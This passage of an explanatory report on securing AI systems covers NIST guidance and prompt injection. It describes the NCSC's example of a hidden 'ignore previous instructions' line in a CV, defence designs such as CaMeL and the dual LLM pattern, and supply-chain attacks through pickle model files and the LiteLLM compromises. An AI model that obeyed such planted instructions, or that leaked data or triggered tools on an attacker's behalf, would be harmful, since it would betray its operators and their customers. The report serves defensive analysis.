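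NIST's other project works at a higher level than the overlays. Its Cybersecurity Framework describes the results an organisation should achieve, such as detecting an attack or recovering from one, and leaves the choice of controls open. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft version of the framework that prioritises these results for organisations affected by AI. It is not meant to replace existing frameworks. Only one of the profile's three focus areas covers securing AI systems. The others cover using AI to defend a network and withstanding attackers who use AI, so an organisation with no AI system of its own could still use much of the profile.

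This profile is also unfinished. The preliminary draft appeared in December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, but in the autumn its *Cyber SI Profile* website, which uses the project's new name, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile will be voluntary, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark of whether a company took enough care. If they do, it will matter a great deal whether a company can prove that it followed the advice.

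### Whether anyone can verify the additions

An auditor could verify some of the additions in a few minutes. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping weights separate from training data, publishing a cryptographic hash of each model (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and testing a model again after retraining. The auditor can look at the folders, recompute the hash and compare the dates of the tests and training runs.

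She would have more trouble with the recommendation to scan all models for backdoors. She can confirm that the retailer ran a scanner and that it found nothing, but she can't conclude that the model is clean unless she knows how many backdoors the scanner misses. Booth and colleagues give no such figure and name no method. They describe what to do and say that NIST may later add examples of how to do it. They also call their document a starting point and not a checklist. That is sensible because organisations face different risks, but it makes it hard to say that anyone has failed to follow the document.

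The overlay outline has a similar weakness. For the control on quality metrics, NIST suggests measuring "acceptable levels of trust and reliability" in the training data and the algorithms, and it expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails their own metrics. But NIST proposes no unit for trust and no minimum score, so the retailer could meet this control by setting a standard that its model easily passes.

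At a January 2026 workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, people who would have to use the guidance told NIST that testing and managing AI systems was a common difficulty. They discussed metrics, benchmarks and certification as possible help, but they also asked NIST to avoid guidelines that are too specific, because the technology changes quickly and detailed advice would soon be out of date. These aims conflict, because a test that two auditors would score the same way has to be specific, and a specific test for AI may not stay useful for long. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) lists both the stability of the profile over time and ideas for specific guidance among the main themes.

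Workshop participants generally supported the profile, though people who attend such a workshop are likely to be sympathetic. NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and in the consultation around it, but its summaries give only the broad themes, so they don't show how many people objected or why.

One possible complaint about separate guidance for AI is duplication. Spring and Bawa argue that a separate process for AI would take time and money to achieve similar results, and the same argument applies to separate guidance. NIST's overlay outline gives them some support. In many entries, NIST assumes that the organisation can build on its existing processes, and the list of further controls to consider even includes automatic voltage regulation for the power supply, which is not specific to AI. The guidance documents also repeat one another. For example, the 2023 guidelines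 and SP 800-218A both advise developers to hash model files. NIST acknowledges that developers would benefit from a map showing which SP 800-53 controls correspond to which practices in SP 800-218A, but says that producing one depends on resources.

Repeating a general rule for AI can still be useful, because people often apply such rules only to the things they usually think of. The retailer may have an excellent policy on recording system configurations but never have applied it to a 14-gigabyte file of weights or the model's standing instructions. NIST's entry on baseline configuration mainly states that model settings, data pipelines and machine-learning libraries belong in the configuration record too. The reminder adds no new principle, but it could save the engineer a long search when she needs to know which version of the model sent a strange reply.

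Critics on the other side object that the additions treat a model too much like code. For example, SP 800-218A puts its recommendation to scan models for backdoors under the practice of reviewing "human-readable code", although people cannot read the billions of numbers in a model as they read code. The overlay outline recommends checking a model's input for hidden system commands much as programmers detect SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. That may work for a predictive model that takes in sensor measurements, but it would be much harder for a model that takes in customers' emails, which can contain any words.

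Booth and colleagues do not claim that all their recommendations will succeed. They warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. They also write that security guarantees are hard to obtain for the stages that produce the weights, and ask organisations to do what they can there and document what remains uncovered. This leaves a large gap, since the weights determine how the model behaves.

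Some of the additions would help even if the critics are right that nobody can assure a model, because they limit what a bad model can do. Booth and colleagues suggest checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a person involved, and being ready to switch from a model to other means at any time. The 2023 guidelines recommend restricting the actions an AI component can trigger, with safeguards outside the AI if necessary. The retailer could have its refund service reject any refund above a fixed sum unless an employee approves it, and could keep enough trained staff to answer emails by hand. An auditor can check both measures without knowing anything about the weights. But a company that bought the model to save on staff costs may not want to pay for those employees.

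## The view that a language model cannot be secured as other software is

Some specialists doubt that any set of additions will make a language model secure. They would still have the furniture retailer patch its servers and keep track of its model files, but they think the model has a weakness this work cannot repair, because anyone who can supply it with text can try to give it instructions. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, made this argument for the agency in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His post is about how a language model handles text, but his case is strengthened by two broader points about machine learning, which are that nobody wrote the model's behaviour or can fully specify what it should be.

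### Behaviour that nobody wrote or specified

Because the model's behaviour comes from training, an engineer has no rule to look up and can only find out how it will answer an email by sending it that email.

Testing makes up for some of this, but a tester needs to know the right answer. For the refund service, a one-paragraph specification could define the correct refund, either the full price or nothing, for any price, delivery date and return date. Nobody could write a specification that gives the right reply to every email a customer might send. For example, "Be polite and follow the returns policy" doesn't determine what the model should tell a widow whose husband ordered the sofa before he died.

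Plenty of ordinary software has no complete specification either, and the retailer can be secure without a perfect reply to every email. It mainly needs certain things never to happen. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) define a modest requirement of this kind in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Let s be the retailer's standing instructions, and let u and u′ be two versions of an email with the same meaning, one in plain English and one in an encoding such as base64. The requirement is that C(s, u) = C(s, u′) for every such pair, where C is the model's decisions about what to refuse and which tools to call. A customer whose plain request fails then can't succeed by encoding it. But a message has an unlimited number of encodings, and engineers can train and test on only finitely many, so Pant and colleagues conclude that training can't guarantee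 even this modest requirement.

Taken alone, this argument would imply that ordinary software cannot be secured either. The refund service accepts more combinations of dates and prices than anyone will ever test, but a programmer can read the line of code that compares the dates and see that it works for all of them. The lack of a specification is serious mainly because nobody can read a model's weights and work out how it will behave in untested cases.

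### How a parameterised query stops SQL injection

SQL is the language in which most programs query their databases. Suppose the retailer's website asks for an email address and looks up that customer's orders. A careless programmer might build the query by pasting whatever the customer types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'anna@example.com'`

If the customer types `' OR '1'='1` instead of her address, the database receives this:

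`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

Her first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database reads the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, every order meets the condition, and she sees what every other customer bought. The database ran part of her text as an instruction, although the programmer meant all of it as data.

A parameterised query prevents this by changing the order of events. The program first sends the query with a gap in it:

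`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The database parses this as an instruction to find the orders whose email field equals some value. The program sends what the customer typed only after the parsing is finished, so the database just compares her text, quotation marks included, with the stored addresses. No customer's address is `' OR '1'='1`, so it returns nothing.

Fixing the structure of an SQL query stops injection attacks, however clever, without the programmer having to recognise them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this approach succeeded where attempts to detect malicious queries had failed. According to David C, however, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and websites became safer only after a decade of breaches had led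 to better defaults. He fears a similar wave for AI.

### Why the same repair is unavailable for a prompt

Prompt injection got its name in 2022 from its resemblance to SQL injection. David C illustrates the attack with a system for recruiters, which instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements and then adds the text of the CV. A candidate hides a line in her CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it.

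Most such programs already use a template with a gap for the CV, like the gap in the query, but this doesn't help because nothing processes the template before the CV goes in. The program joins the two into a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that the model works on. The model calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, adds it and repeats the calculation. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'", so at no point has the system fixed the task and limited the CV to being data for it.

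Developers put tags around outside text in a prompt or add labels that show who is speaking, and they train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes these tags and labels as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

According to this 2026 survey, it is hard to make the labels effective because they are only more tokens in the same sequence. They make the model less likely to follow the line in the CV but can't rule it out, whereas a database cannot run a value as a command if the value arrives after it has parsed the query.

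Pant and colleagues try to prove this. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "approve" gets the same vector whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. Suppose an observer has to guess from a vector whether the text came from a trusted source, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common. Her lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if their distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, she is wrong at least 5 percent of the time, and she can avoid all mistakes only if TV is 1.

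The formula is standard statistics, so the proof depends on the overlap. The initial vectors obviously overlap. But the later layers of a model combine each word with its position and surroundings, and could in principle keep the recruiter's words separate from the candidate's. Pant and colleagues assume an overlap in these layers too, citing attacks that work on real models. Their proof therefore does not establish their claim that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible. They also exempt any future architecture that enforces the separation, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders. David C writes more cautiously that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

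### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

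Engineers can fix a compiler like this by having it use the customer's permissions for any file the customer names, and its own permissions only for its own files. This works because the compiler can tell which file names came from the customer.

The retailer's model is in a similar position when a customer's email leads it to request a refund. Hardy's kind of repair would require the model to distinguish requests that originated with the retailer from those that originated with the customer. But it produces both from one sequence of tokens, with no reliable record of where each request originated. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

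He concludes that a developer should assume an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the model's tools would allow. If the company can't accept the risk that remains after precautions, he thinks it may have picked a poor use for a language model. His position is stricter than the concession CISA's officials made about adversarial inputs, which they expected defenders to manage much as they manage evasion of intrusion detectors.

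### Reducing a risk and removing it

The NCSC has also given advice that seems to support the opposite view. In 2024 guidance written with the NSA and other agencies, it told organisations to validate and sanitise all input data "to reduce the risk" of malicious input, such as prompt injection, reaching an AI system. In ordinary software, these measures often remove the risk completely, as when a form accepts only an eight-digit order number.

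Read literally, the two documents agree. The guidance says its measures reduce the risk of prompt injection, and David C also recommends measures that reduce it, such as putting tags around outside text. He objects to products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and he is wary of filters that block known phrases because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Researchers who tailor their attacks to a particular filter usually get past it.

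But a busy reader would make different decisions depending on which document they read. The 2024 guidance covers the matter in one bullet point and leaves out how much risk remains. A web developer who read it could easily add an input filter and consider the problem solved. David C says he has noticed this misunderstanding in many security professionals, and in his own post he treats filtering as secondary to limiting what the system can do.

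The difference between reducing a risk and removing it matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results from prompt injection tests on coding agents running Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can send a hundred emails for free. The retailer's best hope is to notice the early attempts before one succeeds, and David C advises companies to log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries.

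### Limits outside the model

A defender of standard practice can accept nearly all of this and still reply that restricting what an untrustworthy component can do is ordinary security work. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security tools for AI agents, trace the ideas behind such restrictions to the 1970s. One is the reference monitor, a small mechanism that checks every access and that nobody can bypass or tamper with. Another is a rule from Kenneth Biba's work on data integrity: a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to the data's level of trust and can no longer authorise important actions.

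David C recommends almost the same rule, that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. He takes it from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. He also wants deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules in ordinary code, and ties his recommendations to the ETSI specification. He and the standards bodies therefore largely agree about what the retailer should build, but they differ over whether the model can ever be one of the trusted parts.

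Fixed rules also avoid the need for a complete specification. The retailer can't specify every good reply, but it can specify a limit on unapproved refunds, and an engineer can test that rule and read the code that enforces it. Pant and colleagues state that their impossibility result doesn't apply when a policy engine outside the model decides which tools the model may use.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a detailed version called CaMeL. Suppose a manager asks the retailer's assistant to email the warehouse a summary of today's complaints. One model, which sees the manager's request but none of the complaints, writes a short program to fetch the complaints, have them summarised and send the result to the warehouse. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and calls a second model to write the summary. This second model reads the complaints but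 has no tools. The interpreter also labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the labels before every tool call.

A complaint might contain an order to forward the customer list to an outside address. The order may mislead the second model, but that model can't send anything, and no step in the program does. The attacker could still falsify the summary.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking jobs, compared with 84 percent for a system without defences. No injection of the kinds CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so it would cost considerably more to run. Debenedetti and colleagues also found ways to leak information from CaMeL, their own system, for instance by triggering an error whose occurrence reveals something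 about the private data.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs of this type. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that nobody anticipated fail |
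| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | An injection can still alter the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as a number | A document can still misrepresent itself |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text; a model without tools reads it and returns a value the first one can't open | The value itself may be false or malicious |
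| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | An injection can still alter the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer can't take up details from the prompt |

Map-reduce deals with most of the NCSC's CV problem. A separate model reads each CV and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, and an ordinary program ranks the forms. The form has no field for the hidden line asking for approval, so the ranking program never receives it. Nor can a candidate use her CV to disparage the others. She might still get the model to enter a false twenty years of experience, but she could have written that lie openly. The recruiter has to choose the criteria in advance and gives up free-form comments on the candidates.

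Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a furniture retailer's chatbot among their ten case studies. Their strictest design for it compares each message with a list of permitted requests and refuses anything too different, including legitimate requests that the developers forgot to list. They discuss these trade-offs without measuring them, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

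### How well the designs work and what they cost

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026), of the security company Trend Micro, took 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent and tried them on a system split into two agents. One agent read the incoming messages and the other had the tools to act. Only two of the attacks (0.31 percent) still worked, and none did when the reading agent also had to pass on its findings in a rigid format. With the format but no split, 14.18 percent worked, so the split was the more effective defense. However, the attacks predated the split, and an attacker who knew about it might have written different ones.

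Narisetty and colleagues did try to adapt their attack when they tested Progent, a tool that checks each tool call against a policy of least privilege. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adapted attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6 percent. They suspect that disguising the attack also made it less persuasive. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1 percent of its tasks instead of 45.2 percent and needed about fifteen times as many calls to a model. The results varied widely by type of task. In the banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 19.0 to 1.9 percent and the agent completed as many tasks as before, but in the workplace chat tasks it completed fewer than half as many. The test was small, used a weak model and has not been peer reviewed. Progent also uses a language model to write its policies, so the rules are less fixed than they appear.

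*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control on five models, has the most discouraging results. In nine of the ten comparisons, the range of statistical uncertainty overlapped with the undefended system's result. Progent reduced usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The CaMeL-style control reduced usefulness less but barely affected the attacks. The researchers adapted both tools for agents that work through a shell, a text interface for running commands, and limit their conclusion to those adaptations.

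The shell may explain some of the difference from the other tests. Permission to email the warehouse is narrow, but a single shell command can do many things depending on the environment it runs in. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers alter that environment so that a harmless-looking, pre-approved command carried out their instructions. The list of approved commands helped the attackers because it let the command run without confirmation. The protection a fixed rule outside the model provides therefore depends on how well its author understands what each permitted action can do.

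Looser designs try to keep more usefulness. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and sends short hints to another that can act. The developers can allow longer hints, which makes the system more useful but less secure. The system substantially reduced successful attacks and kept much of the original usefulness. It offers no formal guarantee, however, and its developers accept that stronger attacks might defeat it.

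Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, offers a security guarantee, which he checked with a proof assistant. In his setting, a trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call. He compares this agent with a hypothetical one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows outsiders' instructions. He counts the real agent as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that she could not learn from the hypothetical one.

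In one example, Alice asks for a summary of an email while the agent has her account number in memory. The email tells the model to fetch a web address containing that number, which would send the number to the attacker. The twin fetches nothing, so this counts as a leak. If the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email, the model can still attempt the call, but it fails. Dongol proves that this prevents every such leak if the monitor withdraws all the tools an injection could use and never gives them back. He assumes that each injection triggers only one call and that the model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. If the monitor withdraws the tools any later, the model can first send out whatever it already has in memory.

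Under this guarantee, the retailer's assistant couldn't answer emails after reading them, as its job requires, because the monitor would have taken away its ability to send. Dongol points out that his criterion doesn't measure this loss, since a monitor that denies everything would pass. His proof covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an undeserved refund, which reveals no secret. It also doesn't apply to any agent whose model chooses every step as it goes.

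Few companies could simply install one of these designs. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream software for running agents has adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM design. Many practitioners instead use a rule of thumb from Meta, under which an agent working without human approval may have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. The retailer's assistant has all three, so an employee would have to approve its actions. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, says that even two can be too many.

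The protection depends on what the employee approves. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits the next message regardless of its content, and the injection causes that message to include her private data. If she approves the exact text, only that text can go out, though an attacker who times the messages may still learn a little. An employee who has to approve hundreds of replies a day will also stop reading them carefully.

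Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem to be tasks in which untrusted text must trigger an important action. Refunds are one example, because the retailer pays them in response to a customer's email. The retailer can keep the model from deciding whether to give a refund by having the refund service check the payment and the warehouse's record that the sofa came back. An injected instruction could then do little more than start a claim that the customer could have made on the website. The model would still save the staff some typing, but they would have to handle every case the records don't settle, such as a sofa that arrived with a broken leg.

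## Attacks through model files and the software around a model

CISA officials argued in 2023 that attackers would find an AI system's conventional parts the easier target, but they gave no figures. There is now evidence to compare with their argument. Attackers have hidden code in model files and broken into projects that produce libraries for AI developers, and researchers have measured how much outside software an AI system contains.

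### How loading a model can run code

A running program holds a model in memory as many grids of numbers, together with their names and the connections between them. To save the model or send it over the internet, a program has to turn all this into a single sequence of bytes. Programmers call this serialisation, and a server reverses it every time it loads the model.

Python's built-in format for saving objects is pickle. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes it as the loading method underneath PyTorch. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows in order to rebuild the saved objects. Most of them only put a number or a piece of text on a pile of intermediate results. One instruction fetches a function by name from any library on the computer, and another calls that function with whatever is on top of the pile. A legitimate model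 file uses these two instructions to call the PyTorch function that assembles a grid of numbers. An attacker can use them to fetch and call `os.system`, which passes a line of text to the operating system as a command.

The command runs while the file is loading, with all the permissions of the account that loaded it. If the furniture retailer's engineer tries out a model on her laptop, the command can read her saved passwords. The attacker can also leave the real weights in the file, so that the model works normally afterwards and she has no reason to suspect anything.

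PyTorch reduced this risk in January 2025, when version 2.6 began to refuse, by default, any function outside an approved list. Developers can still turn the restriction off. Earlier versions offered it as an option, but a flaw in those versions (CVE-2025-32434) let a specially made file run code even with the restriction on.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The first eight bytes of the file give the length of a plain-text header, which lists each grid's name, dimensions, number type, and the positions where its bytes begin and end. The rest of the file is raw numbers. If the header describes a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the positions must span exactly 33,554,432 bytes, or the loader rejects the file. An attacker can still put any numbers in the file, but the format gives her no way to make the loader call a function.

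Running a model also requires code that combines the numbers in the weights file. For well-known designs, a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers already contains that code. The publisher of an unusual model often includes its own Python files with the weights, and Transformers will run them if the developer sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The instructions on a model's page may include setting this option. The retailer could then have a safe weights file but still run a stranger's program, with the same permissions a malicious pickle would have.

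Attackers can also use configuration files. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Ding and others on configurations that trigger code during loading even when the model file is unchanged. They also cite backdoors that researchers built into a model's structure using functions of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, so that the harmful behaviour is part of the model's calculation. Safetensors still does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

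### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In February 2024, researchers disclosed that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face contained code that would run on any machine that loaded them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) credits the discovery to JFrog, a software security company.

Later counts are much larger but measure something broader. In January 2026, a database maintained by Protect AI, whose scans Hugging Face uses, listed 16,977 models with security problems. That is about one in 80 of the 1.4 million repositories the company had scanned by April 2025, and presumably a smaller share of what it had scanned by January. The database covers code that runs when a model is loaded, backdoors in a model's structure, and unsafe operations that act while the model runs. The total does not separate deliberate attacks from careless packaging.

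To find out whether anyone uses these models, Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1 percent) in at least one project, and the names appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. One model that sorts text by sentiment had over 655,000 downloads, although the database listed it for running code through pickle. Its name appeared in 449 projects, other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and 82 applications on Hugging Face used it. The search also counted names in lists and comments that don't load the model, so the totals probably overstate actual use.

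How developers handle the models is more worrying. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 projects and looked for recurring patterns in the code around each model's name. None of the patterns included code that verified where the model came from or cleaned it before loading. Developers often bypassed the loader's security settings or relied on the library's defaults.

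### How far to trust a scanner

A scanner for pickle files reads the instructions without running them and looks for calls to functions on its list of dangerous ones. But a Python installation has many thousands of functions, and some that look harmless will call a dangerous one if given the right input. The attacker needs to find only one that is missing from the list. A scanner may also fail on a damaged file and report nothing, even though Python runs the instructions in order and will therefore run a command placed before the damaged part.

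Liu and others, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, made hidden pickle payloads that got past current tools, including the widely used PickleScan. This shows that an attacker who studies a scanner can beat it. Their work doesn't measure the share of real malicious files that get through, which would be hard to estimate because nobody has found the missed files. The figure of 16,977 may therefore overcount attacks and still miss the most skilful ones.

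The retailer can avoid much of this uncertainty by accepting only safetensors files and refusing any code shipped with them, so that it doesn't have to rely on the scanner to read pickles correctly. But some models will be unavailable until somebody converts them, and the person who converts a pickle file has to load it first.

### Names that lead to the wrong model

A program usually requests a model by the publisher's name and the model's name, and both can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues mention research by Li and others on malicious repositories disguised as popular models. An attacker might register a publisher's name with one letter changed, copy the original description and wait for someone to mistype the real name or pick the wrong search result.

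Re-registration is harder for the victim to notice because it doesn't depend on the victim making a mistake when downloading. Suppose the retailer's server fetches its model by name every time it restarts. The small company that published the model closes and deletes its account, and the repository lets someone else take the name. The new owner uploads a different model under the old name, and the retailer's server loads it at the next restart, although nobody at the retailer has changed anything. Keeping a local copy prevents this, as does requesting an exact version by its hash, because the new owner can't produce a different file with the same hash.

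Packages have the same weakness, and AI has added a new version of it. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of Zentera Systems, describes a campaign called Phantom Raven. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The attackers watch for these invented names and publish malware under them in public repositories, so that the next developer or agent to follow the recommendation installs it.

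### How much code the deployer never chose

The retailer's engineer installed dozens of packages with one command. Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much software a complete AI system brings in this way. They listed the jobs such a system involves, from collecting data to serving answers, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept the 48 projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog.

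Those 48 projects directly depend on 4,664 packages. Package managers then added everything those packages need in turn, which brought the total to 11,508. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages add another 309 million, so an operator who selects these projects also gets nearly four lines of unselected package code for every line of project code. An opinion piece by three academics in Business Today rounds these figures to around 50 projects and 12,000 packages.

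The retailer trains no model from scratch and collects no large datasets, so it would run only a few of the 48, and its own total would be smaller. The count is too low in other respects, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects and left out what a system needs only while running, such as graphics drivers. The line count is also a poor guide to how much of the code ever runs. But a package can do harm even if no program uses it, as one of the LiteLLM releases of March 2026 did.

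### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models in one standard form. Programmers install it from PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, about 15 to 20 million times a week. Many of them get it without choosing it, because it comes with a tool they use for building agents.

The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. According to Akamai (2026), the group exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's project to steal an access token. Three weeks later, on 19 March, it used the token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's tool for GitHub. Any project that requested the tool by one of those 76 labels then ran the attackers'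 code.

LiteLLM's build system was among those that ran the security scanner Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that made the attack so damaging to it. The build system fetched whatever version of Trivy was current, all the steps of a build shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored permanently in that environment. The tampered scanner could therefore read the credentials, which gave the attackers the company's publishing rights.

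At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and 13 minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so customers who read it would not have found the attack. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in LiteLLM's server component. Version 1.82.8 also included a `.pth` file, which Python processes every time it starts. On any computer with this version, the malware therefore ran whenever someone started a Python program, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

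FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware then collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets from the infected machine. It encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like LiteLLM's but wasn't. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together, the malware also read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a lasting backdoor on every server. None of these steps involved a model's weights or its answers, so at the retailer, the thieves might have stolen the password to the order database while the assistant went on answering emails as usual.

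FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, found the attack because the malware had a bug. The malicious file started a new Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until the machine crashed. LiteLLM was on that machine because a plugin in Cursor, the coding tool, depended on it.

Accounts differ on how long the danger lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes, and Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's account is more credible because its staff imposed the quarantine and their timeline places the first complaint 79 minutes in. Neither download figure shows how many victims there were, because one company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

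Whether a project escaped depended largely on whether it pinned its dependencies, which means naming the exact version of each to install. PyPI compared the malicious downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic and concluded that 40 to 50 percent of installations took whatever version was newest. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent of which would have accepted the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, was safe because its makers had pinned their dependencies.

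The stolen data surfaced in August. Hudson Rock (2026), a security company, obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and matched 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce among the matched companies. A match means the malware ran somewhere connected to the company. It does not prove that anyone later used the credentials against the company. Another security company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. That figure is almost exactly the number of files in the archive, so it may be a count of files rather than pipelines.

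### The second attack on LiteLLM

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM tightened its release process after March by signing its container images and allowing only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, to publish. Attackers still got malware into version 1.107.0 on 21 October. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline had built, signed and published the malicious release, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

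The cause was a mistake any software company could make. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises LiteLLM's own investigation, someone at the company put a file containing a master key into a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to reach an internal system and take the organisation owner's access token, and through that obtained the tokens of two more engineers. Earlier in the week of the release, the company had relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

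PyPI offered the package for less than two hours, and it was downloaded about 49,000 times in that period. This time the official container images were infected too, including the one labelled "latest". Help Net Security reports that about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see whether they gave access to AI models. Such access is a new target for an old method of attack, and criminals who get it can run models at the victim's expense.

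### Accidental flaws in serving software

The programs that serve models also have accidental flaws. LiteLLM Proxy, the server version of LiteLLM, sits between a company's programs and the models they use. It checks each caller's key and forwards the request rather than running the model itself. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that the key check in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 was open to SQL injection (CVE-2026-42208). Because the flaw was in the key check, an attacker could have exploited it without a valid key. The proxy's database is a valuable target because it can hold credentials for every model provider the company uses.

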